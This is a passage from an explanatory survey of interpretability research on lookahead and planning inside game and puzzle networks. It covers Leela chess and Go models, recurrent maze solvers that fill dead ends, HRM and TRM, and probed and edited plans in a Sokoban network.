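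The claim that Leela represents particular future moves and that its choice depends on them holds even if Leela is recognizing a multi-move pattern, because the pattern would have to represent those moves too. The evidence does not prove that Leela runs a general search that would work equally well on unfamiliar kinds of position. The strong dependence on where the pieces land suggests that its method is specialized. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead along a single line, and said they had not tested whether it compares several lines.

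### How a Go network reads ladders

A study of a Go network shows how specialized such a mechanism can be. In a *ladder*, the attacker repeatedly leaves the defender's group of stones with only one empty neighboring point, and the defender extends the group each time to escape. The stones form a staircase across the board, and when it reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole group. But if the defender already has a stone in the path, called a *ladder breaker*, the group can connect to it and escape, so the attacker should not continue the ladder.

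Ladders are easy for human beginners to understand but hard for Go programs, and several programs have relied on separate code to read them. One of KataGo's input features marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) therefore studied Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is.

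Du built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network can therefore read at least simple ladders without a search program to play them out.

Leela Zero is a convolutional network with 40 layers of 256 *channels* each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du patched activations from boards with a ladder breaker into runs on boards without one. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full effect of a breaker. Du measures this effect on a logarithmic scale, and 79.9% corresponds to lowering the average probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the full effect.

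The network reaches this judgment about as early as its design allows. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, so in one of Du's examples it needs at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move. A ladder takes four moves, two by each side, to advance one row and one column, so a breaker eight rows and eight columns away is about 32 moves ahead in the game but only four layers away in the network. Leela Zero appears to detect whether a stone stands in the path without working through the intermediate moves.

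This check gives the same answer as a very deep lookahead, but only for one pattern. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. The channel detects a stone in the relevant place whether or not there is a ladder, so other parts of the network must recognize the ladder. Channel 118 also covers ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions. The other directions appear to have their own similar channels, because a convolutional network has to learn each orientation separately. Leela Zero's judgment was much worse when the ladder was shorter or longer than the two lengths in Du's dataset. Du suspects that long ladders are rare in training because strong players almost never play them out.

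The ladder mechanism is a borderline case of lookahead. It determines where a line of play would lead from the current board, without representing the moves in between. Leela's handling of the knight sacrifice is closer to ordinary lookahead, because the network represents the particular move that comes next.

A commenter on Du's post saw the same reliance on special cases in how Leela Zero counts *liberties*, the empty points next to a group. In some positions, it fails to recognize that a large group has only one liberty left and that the opponent can capture it on the next move. The commenter inferred that such networks learn layers of heuristics instead of a correct general algorithm for counting, and that these heuristics almost always work but fail in rare cases that training put little pressure on the network to correct.

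## Winning chess moves that the network finds and then rejects

Jenner and colleagues found lookahead in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles in which the same network plays the wrong move, although one of its intermediate layers ranks the right move first. The network still shows signs of lookahead in these puzzles, but its last layers favor a move that looks safer. The first version of the paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), already reported that the network discards correct solutions, and later versions added an explanation.

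### Reading a move from every layer

A network normally outputs a policy only after its last layer. The *logit lens*, a technique from research on language models, estimates what the output would be if the network stopped earlier. Each of Leela's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Both steps have the form

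h′ = norm(α·h + g(h)),

where h stands for the activations, g(h) is what the step adds, α is a constant and norm rescales the result. To read a policy after layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set g(h) to zero in every later step. They then pass the result to the policy head, the part of the network that turns activations into move probabilities. They keep the rescaling because the policy head learned to work with rescaled activations. Some researchers instead train a separate decoder for each layer, but such decoders learn to reproduce the final output, so they would hide the disagreements that this study is about.

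The policy head was not trained on the outputs of intermediate layers, so these policies could have been meaningless. To check, the team had the policies play a tournament against one another, with each always choosing its most probable move.

| Policy read after | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
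| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises by 642 points up to layer 5, by only 89 over the next five layers, and by 1,186 over the last four. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves is only weakly related to the final ranking, yet the policies at every depth concentrate probability on their top moves to about the same degree. The network therefore keeps reordering its candidates, whereas the predictions of language models typically converge smoothly.

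In one puzzle, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing a knight on g3. The policy read from the input encoding, before any information has moved between squares, mostly favors queen moves. The first few layers favor captures. The knight sacrifice is briefly the top move at layer 6, but at layers 9 and 10 the top move is a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12, a rook move toward White's king gets 52%. The sacrifice then reaches 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues see recognizable chess heuristics of increasing complexity in this sequence.

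### Puzzles solved halfway through

A *forgotten puzzle* is one in which the right move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. To collect them, the team used much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that the full network had to miss the first move. It still had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while the same kind of selection produced 23,601 solved ones. Forgotten puzzles are less common in an ordinary sample, where the published percentages imply about 450 among 10,000 Lichess puzzles.

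In one of them, Black can give up the queen on f1 and mate with the rook on the next move.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

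A simple preference for captures would produce the 45.7% at layer 0, where the losing capture on h2 also scores well, so this figure doesn't show that the network has found the mate. By layer 12, the winning capture has risen to 88.3% and the losing one has fallen almost to zero, which such a preference can't explain. A forgotten puzzle can therefore be one that an early layer got right by luck, and the definition doesn't separate these cases from real solutions.

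In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network replaces it with a quiet move. In an earlier version of the set, 88.6% of the 7,901 puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26.4% of the solved puzzles in the ordinary sample. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the filters favor sacrifices whether or not Leela solves the puzzle.

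In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head, which estimates the result of the game, rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. A one-step lookahead using the value head would therefore reject nearly all of these mistakes, but it takes extra forward passes to evaluate the position after each move. At the puzzle position itself, the value head's assessment is unfavorable, like the policy's. It gives an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles, and its estimate rises to 75.6% only after the right move is played.

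The low estimate is roughly the result expected from the network's own policy. Sandmann and colleagues weighted the value head's estimate after each legal move by the policy's probability of playing that move. This gave a winning chance of 23.0%, more than half of which came from the right move. The value head can therefore give a low estimate even when the policy assigns some probability to a winning move. This may partly explain why Leela's estimates were so low in the composed problems in the previous section, including those it solved.

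### Signs of lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests from the original lookahead study to find out whether the network plays the wrong move because its lookahead fails in these positions.

Patching the square where the player's next move lands (the 3rd move of the line) again had an unusually large effect on the right move's log odds. The team counted lookahead as present in a puzzle if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test.

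Head L12H12 also still carried information back from the 3rd move to the 1st. Setting the one attention weight that carries it to zero lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen sacrifice above, it reduced the right move's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

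On the forgotten puzzles, a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

These results show that the usual traces of lookahead are present, but not that lookahead produced the intermediate solution. A further test addressed that question more directly by removing the same L12H12 weight in 2,068 puzzles where lookahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were removed instead. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These two figures are lower bounds on how often the intermediate solution needed lookahead, because the information can also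 travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of these puzzles, the test did not show that it was needed.

The override happens late. In 62.8% of the earlier set of 7,901 puzzles, the right move still led after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step must have changed the choice. That step's output is also far larger than that of any earlier feed-forward step. In the current set, however, the right move leads at layer 13 in only 43.7% of puzzles, so in many others it had already lost its lead before the last layer began. In some puzzles, the last attention step may restore the lead before the feed-forward step removes it again.

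### Steering the network toward riskier play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain learned *priors* for safe play, meaning general preferences that usually serve the network well. They had no direct measure of what counts as safe inside Leela, so they substituted hand-written evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats, which score a position in hundredths of a pawn.

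For each legal move m, they computed Δc(m), the change in a term c that the move causes. A layer's preference for that term is the average change under its policy π:

preference = Σ_m π(m) · Δc(m).

If one move improves the king's safety by 20 and another reduces it by 30, a layer that gives each move a 50% probability has a preference of −5 for king safety, and a layer that gives them 80% and 20% has a preference of +10. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on creating threats and exposing the enemy king.

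That trend alone would be weak evidence, because the late layers also play much better chess, and a stronger player leaves fewer pieces and kings in danger. The team therefore intervened on the preference by *steering*, adding a fixed direction to the network's activations. They calculated which change in a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a term, averaged it over many positions, and added or subtracted the resulting direction on all 64 squares.

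The best steering setting reduced the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats and was applied at layer 13, just before the last layer. It raised the share of solved puzzles in the ordinary sample from 88.6% to 92.4%, with the strength chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other. Steering in 50 random directions, with strengths chosen the same way, did substantially worse.

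With the strength fixed at its best value, the network solved 519 more puzzles from the ordinary sample but failed 129 that it had solved before, about 1.5% of those it had previously solved. The team then tested the same setting on the separate set of forgotten puzzles, after removing 53 that also appeared in the sample, and the network solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. The network had originally failed all of these puzzles, so the ordinary sample gives a better idea of how often the setting causes new failures.

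The intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. In most puzzles the winning move is forcing, so making the network favor captures and checks in general would help even if safety had nothing to do with the errors. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each Stockfish term separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Terms that separated them better also tended to steer better, but the relationship was only moderate. Three of the four safety terms had larger effects than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers, and its effect was close to the prediction.

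Steering at layer 2 toward attacking the enemy king also supports the idea of a late override. It worked almost as well, with 92.1% of puzzles solved, though it caused 186 regressions. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in log odds appeared only in the final layer. The early change therefore mostly weakened the override and did little to strengthen the right move beforehand.

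These experiments give good evidence that preferences related to safety contribute to the errors but, as the team acknowledges, they don't identify the components that implement those preferences. The Stockfish terms are also only proxies, since they score the position one move later and Leela may use features that match no hand-written term.

### What training and search would have chosen

Leela's policy is trained to match the visit counts of a tree search and gets no direct reward for solving puzzles. If that search also favored the quiet moves, the network would be choosing them as it was trained to. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from each puzzle position with the settings used in Leela's training. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore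 have favored the correct move, but they most likely never came up.

The table compares the policies from the last two layers using the loss that trains Leela's policy, where lower is better.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits on the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Loss of the policy at layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Loss of the final policy | 2.22 | 0.52 |

The last layer makes the policy worse on forgotten puzzles and better on solved ones. There are many more solved puzzles, so the layer reduces the average loss over both sets from about 1.21 to 0.98. Training can therefore keep a last layer that hurts the policy in some positions, as long as it helps more in others.

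In normal use, the engine's tree search corrects most of these errors. Once the search tries the right move, the value head usually rates the resulting position highly, and the search returns to it. But the policy gives that move a low probability, which delays the first visit. The team measured the delay by comparing the normal engine with an otherwise identical one that took its policy from layer 13.

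| Search budget in positions | Forgotten puzzles solved, final policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the normal version fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. On the solved puzzles, the layer 13 policy scores 76.7% with a budget of one position and 98.6% with a budget of eight. A little search therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost on these puzzles by leaving out the last layer.

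### Predicting behavior from a mechanism

In the queen sacrifice position, Leela retreats its queen even though its lookahead finds the mate in two. A researcher who assumed that the lookahead decides the move would wrongly predict the sacrifice. Finding a lookahead mechanism, or even showing that it affects a move's probability, does not establish that it determines the output. A wrong move also does not show that the network failed to compute the right one.

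This complicates the hybrid picture, in which a short lookahead corrects the judgments of heuristics. In forgotten puzzles, a general preference for safe moves seems instead to outweigh what lookahead contributed. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran their causal experiments on only one network. They can't say whether the override depends on chess, on this type of transformer or on something more general.

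Language models show related patterns. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts that contained either correct or incorrect examples of a task. Predictions read from early layers were similar in both cases. After a critical layer, accuracy with incorrect examples fell steadily, partly because late attention heads copied false information from the prompt. Unlike Leela's preference for safety, which comes from training, this interference came from the input.

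*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the closer parallel. It tested whether models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families could count how often a letter occurs in a word. The models performed near chance, but probes could read letter counts from their early and middle layers. Late components, mainly the last two feed-forward steps, lowered the probability of the correct answer. Counting letters requires no lookahead, so late suppression doesn't seem to be specific to planning.

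Sandmann and colleagues suspect that such overrides could be harder to correct in language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. Leela's search can find a move to which the policy gives a low probability, because the value head scores the resulting position. A language model samples whole chains of reasoning during this training and learns from those that reach a correct answer. If its learned preferences keep it from ever sampling a correct chain, it has nothing to learn from. This is an argument by analogy, and the study did not test language models.

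## Recurrent networks that solve mazes by repeating a local rule

Leela has to choose a move within 15 layers, while a recurrent network can repeat its block of layers more times on a harder problem. Mazes are a good test of what a network does with the extra steps, because a rule that uses only neighboring cells can find a route across the whole maze if the network repeats it enough.

### Filling dead ends

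*Dead-end filling* closes every open cell that has only one open neighbor, except the start S and the goal G, and repeats until no such cell is left. In the maze below, # marks a wall, each number is the round in which the rule closes that cell, and dots mark cells that stay open.

```
S . . 2 1 # 1
# # . # # # 2
5 6 . . . 4 3
4 # # # . # #
3 2 1 # . . G
```

The first round closes the tips of the three dead ends. The cells behind the tips then have only one open neighbor each, so those cells close in the second round. After six rounds, only the 11 cells of the route from S to G remain. Each round uses information from at most one cell away, but the cell marked 6 closes because a route that turned west there would end after six cells.

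If a dead end has side branches, a junction inside it closes only after all but one of its exits have closed. The number of rounds therefore equals the length of the longest dead end, measured from the route to the farthest tip. A loop-free n×n maze of the kind used in the studies below has (n + 1)²/2 − 1 open cells, so the upper limit is 49 rounds for a 9×9 maze and 1,799 for a 59×59 maze. Most mazes need far fewer, but the limit grows with the area of the maze.

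The rule works only if the maze has no loops. If the wall in the fourth row, third column were open, the passage at the bottom left would form a ring in which every cell has at least two open neighbors. The rule would leave that ring open even though it isn't needed to get from S to G.

### Running longer on larger mazes

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 10,000 mazes of size 13×13. The networks apply the same four-layer block repeatedly. They are convolutional, so each layer combines information only from nearby pixels. The output marks every pixel as on or off the route, and a single wrong pixel counts as a failure.

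Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations, and over 70% when run for 25. Ordinary networks can't run for extra iterations, and they also did worse at equal depth. With 44 layers, they solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, while recurrent networks solved 29.7%.

However, running the network for too many iterations spoiled the answer. In one example, the output was correct after seven iterations, but a few pixels had flipped by the ninth. Schwarzschild and colleagues worked around this by using the output from the iteration with the highest confidence.

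Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem *overthinking* and make two changes to prevent it. *Recall* feeds the original maze into the block at every iteration, so the network can't lose it as the activations change. *Progressive loss* runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to finish from there in a random number of further iterations. This discourages the network from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration.

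The table shows the best accuracy each version reached after training on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no repetition | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent, both changes | 99.9% | 97.3% |

Recall was the change that stopped overthinking on mazes. Accuracy on 13×13 mazes stayed level as networks with recall kept running, instead of falling as it did without recall. The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 using 2,000 iterations, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel out of 166,464. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations, which amounts to 100,004 layers.

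With recall, each iteration has five layers, and each layer can move information by one pixel. A maze cell is two pixels wide in these images, so information travels at most two or three cells per iteration. If the network fills dead ends, it can complete no more than two or three rounds of filling per iteration, which explains why large mazes take so many iterations.

Bansal and colleagues also interfered with networks that had already run for 50 iterations on a 13×13 maze. When they set all the activations to zero, the networks with recall solved the maze again. When they swapped in activations from a different maze, the networks still solved at least 97% of the input mazes. After they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected the route within a few iterations. The answer therefore depends on the input maze and hardly at all on the starting state of the computation,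 though many different rules would pass these tests.

### How closely the network follows the rule

The first evidence for a particular rule came from plots of a network's output. For *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the author trained a network of Bansal and colleagues' design on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze, and plotted the output at each of 40 iterations. Negative values appeared at the dead ends and spread back along the passages, stopping at each junction until all but one of its branches had filled. Positive values spread from the start and goal. The author recognized this as dead-end filling only afterward, from a list of maze algorithms. Similar plots in *NeuralSolver* (2024) suggest that a recurrent network of another design also works inward from the dead ends.

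Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this more strictly in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, running both the algorithm and Bansal and colleagues' trained network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops. The outputs were the same for 98.8% of the mazes, including many where both were wrong. In mazes with loops, the network left the loops in its answer, as the algorithm does.

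The team also tested PI-Net, a related network that searches for a *fixed point*, a state that another iteration would leave unchanged. Both networks had been trained only on 9×9 mazes without loops, in which the start cell had exactly one open neighbor.

| Change to the mazes | Bansal and colleagues' network | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | Solved every test maze with 3,000 iterations | Nearly perfect at smaller sizes, worse above 59×59 |
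| Start cell with several open neighbors, 9×9 | Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% |
| Loops | Accuracy fell sharply | Accuracy fell sharply |

Extra iterations did not help with loops or with the new start cells. Dead-end filling would also fail on loops, but it would solve the mazes with new start cells because it never closes the start. Knutson and colleagues found no pattern in the start-cell errors, except that they were more common when the start cell had more neighbors. The learned rule is therefore close to dead-end filling on the kind of maze used in training and differs from it elsewhere.

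The evidence for the rule comes from the network's outputs. Neither study identified which channels mark a dead end or patched them to see whether the fill would stop. Du did the equivalent for ladders in Leela Zero. Knutson and colleagues say only that the network "emulates" the algorithm, and note that matching it step by step would be stronger evidence. They credit a 2023 study by Schwarzschild and others with some evidence of that kind.

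Knutson and colleagues also found that after 3,000 iterations the network was usually alternating between two states, both of which gave the correct route. This casts doubt on the explanation of Bansal and colleagues, who thought the network could run for so long because it settled at a fixed point. PI-Net did reach a fixed point every time, but it was less accurate on large mazes.

When the team trained new networks on mazes with loops, created by giving each wall a 1% chance of being open, overall accuracy rose sharply. However, the new networks did worse on larger mazes, and the team could not match their outputs to any known algorithm. In the original training data, the shortest route and the cells left after filling dead ends were always the same, so training could not favor one over the other.

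### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its successor

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to recurrent puzzle solvers. Its model, HRM, has 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. HRM consists of two transformer modules. The low-level module updates its state several times, and the high-level module then uses the result to update its own state once. After a few such cycles, HRM produces an answer and can start another pass from its current state, up to 16 passes in all. A separate output estimates whether to stop or continue.

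Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as directing the strategy while the low-level module carries out "the intensive search or refinement". Their evidence was mostly the model's performance on hard puzzles, including 30×30 mazes chosen because their shortest paths are long.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, obtained better results with a simpler design, the *Tiny Recursive Model* (TRM), which uses one two-layer network for both kinds of update and has at most 7 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 75% to 85% on the mazes and from 55% to 87% on a set of very hard Sudokus. Most of the Sudoku gain came from training through a full round of updates instead of only the last step of each module. Without this change, TRM scored 56.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also interprets the two states more simply, as the current answer and intermediate work.

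In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, examined where HRM's gains come from. In these puzzles, a system must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of the original puzzles and 2% on the harder second version. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same setup, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM on the public puzzles, so the two-level design contributed little.

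Repeated passes mattered much more. Allowing a second pass added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. But most of this benefit came from using the extra passes during training. A network trained with 16 passes and run for only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. On these puzzles, repetition seems to help largely by training a better single pass, much as AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from search. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that much of TRM's score depends on a majority vote over altered copies of each puzzle.

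### What the iterations of HRM compute

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that HRM's route through a maze is mostly settled after the first update. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that on mazes, HRM's internal state changes most at the first step. HRM therefore does not appear to solve mazes by slowly spreading a local rule. It can avoid doing so because attention can connect any two cells within one layer. One of HRM's cycles has 12 layers, and by Ma and Sojoudi's formula, a transformer of that depth could in principle take into account everything within 513 steps.

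Rodrigues and Kang used patching to find where HRM stores the route. Replacing the low-level state with one from a different maze, at any step from the fourth on, lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it lowered the share by 26 points. In Sudoku, by contrast, the high-level state held a solution that improved from step to step, so Jolicoeur-Martineau's interpretation of the two states fits HRM better on Sudoku than on mazes.

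Researchers still know little about the rule behind each update. In the same study, probes predicted with about 90% accuracy whether a route was valid or a Sudoku cell was correct, but removing the directions the probes had found did no more damage than removing random directions.

On Sudoku, the later passes matter. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the average error over many puzzles falls smoothly with each pass. On a single puzzle, however, the error usually drops quickly, stays level for many passes, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. During the level stretch, HRM's state is often near a false fixed point, where the answer is wrong but further passes barely change it.

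Ren and Liu compared these states by counting rule violations. Each row, column or box adds 1 for every surplus copy of a digit, so a row with three 5s adds 2. In the example they mapped, the false fixed point was a shallow local minimum, so the count had to rise slightly before falling to zero at the correct solution. HRM may therefore be doing something like reducing conflicts, though Ren and Liu think it is too early to say that it runs an optimization algorithm.

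HRM also failed on some Sudokus with a single empty cell, and it kept a correct answer on only about 75% of nearly finished puzzles. These should be the easiest puzzles for a general solving procedure, but HRM had trained only on very hard ones. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed the problem.

### Whether repeated updates are a search

Dead-end filling returns the same route as a search, but without constructing candidate routes to score or select. Each cell it closes eliminates every route through that cell, and elimination is one of the substeps on Hudson's list. A single application of the rule is a heuristic, because it closes a cell based only on its neighbors. Repeating the rule six times establishes that a passage reaches a dead end six cells later, which is the kind of information lookahead provides. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a post that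 proposed looking for search in maze-solving transformers, treats heuristics and search as a continuum, and this network belongs somewhere in the middle.

A process that compared routes would pick the shorter way around a loop, but Bansal and colleagues' network leaves both ways in its answer. The network scores no options, so calling it a learned optimizer stretches the 2019 definition. The post that first identified the rule calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any start to any goal, but describes that range of goals as too narrow to reveal much about more capable optimizers. The work of the post's author led to a recurrent network that plans in Sokoban.

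*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that maze-solving networks would not apply the same procedure repeatedly. This network does, but its architecture forces it to reuse one block, and the post had excluded strongly recurrent designs from its argument. The case shows that training can produce a clean algorithm when the architecture supplies the loop, but not that an ordinary transformer would develop one.

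HRM comes closer to search in one respect, because its stopping output scores the current answer. But a single run revises one answer at a time, and Ren and Liu found no sign of a strategy for choosing what to try next. They raised its Sudoku accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to the training data and running several saved versions of the network on relabeled copies of each puzzle. They then chose the answer by a vote among the runs that stopped by themselves. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a researcher named Dillon reached 97% by running several networks and keeping the answer from the one that stopped first. This is a search that uses stopping time as the score, but the selection happens outside the networks.

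## A Sokoban network that builds plans from local updates

The maze network that fills dead ends can leave both ways around a loop in its answer, because it never has to follow a route. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a network has to choose one route, follow it move by move and avoid mistakes that it can't undo. Researchers have identified where one recurrent Sokoban network stores its plans and which of its weights build them.

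### A game in which pushes are final

In Sokoban, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The agent can't pull boxes. To push a box away from a wall, the agent would have to stand where the wall is, so a box against a wall can only slide along it. A box in a corner can't move, and if the corner isn't a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

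Less obvious mistakes are just as permanent. For example, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may block another box's only path. In 1997, Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Most of the studies below use Boxoban, a collection of levels with four boxes and an open area of at most 8×8 squares. Its medium and hard sets contain levels that earlier networks failed to solve in ten attempts.

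### A network with no built-in search

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. Each of its layers keeps a separate memory for every square of the board and updates it from the surrounding 3×3 block, using the same weights everywhere. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a *tick*. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation while the agent is moving.

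Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning. The network plays, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than the network's value estimate. Unlike AlphaZero's policy, this network has no tree search to imitate, and it has no program to predict the next board.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. An agent with built-in forward simulation solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates dynamic programming solved 56%. A large ordinary network solved 96%.

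Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from few examples and make good use of extra time. DRC(3,3) did fairly well on all three. When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. After training on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while a smaller DRC network did 33.5% worse. To test extra time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and the network then solved about 5% more of the medium levels.

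This behavior would fit a network that gradually improves a plan, but complicated heuristics might produce the same results.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in a DRC(3,3) network they had trained. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, since its memory has the same layout as the board. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe's possible outputs were the four directions and "never".

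Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. With 160 parameters each, the probes had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves, and they did far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the numbers from neighboring squares barely helped, so the network evidently stores its plan for each square at that square.

Together, the predicted directions form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found examples of routes that grew forward from a box, backward from a target, or several at once. In one level, the network replaced an impossible direct route with a longer one. These were selected examples, but the team also measured the probes' accuracy over 1,000 levels. While the agent stood still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behavior became more accurate with additional ticks.

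To test whether the network uses these plans, the team built levels with a short and a long route. The agent could take either route to walk to the boxes in some levels, and to push a box to a target in others. The researchers then edited the network's memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialized probes.

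| Layer edited | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, so the network's behavior on these levels is fairly easy to change. The team also used only 25 designs of each kind, mirroring and rotating them to get 200 levels. Still, edits based on the trained probes did much better at every layer, and after successful edits the probes often showed a new plan along the long route.

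The plans also appeared at about the same time in training as the benefit from standing still. Over the first 50 million training steps, the more accurately the probes could read the plans of a version of the network, the more additional levels that version tended to solve when it had five extra steps to stand still.

A later experiment supports the probe results. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without showing them the earlier paper. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had taken from that paper. They did best on the probe findings but did not find that plans grow from both ends.

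### Plans of 50 steps and walking in circles

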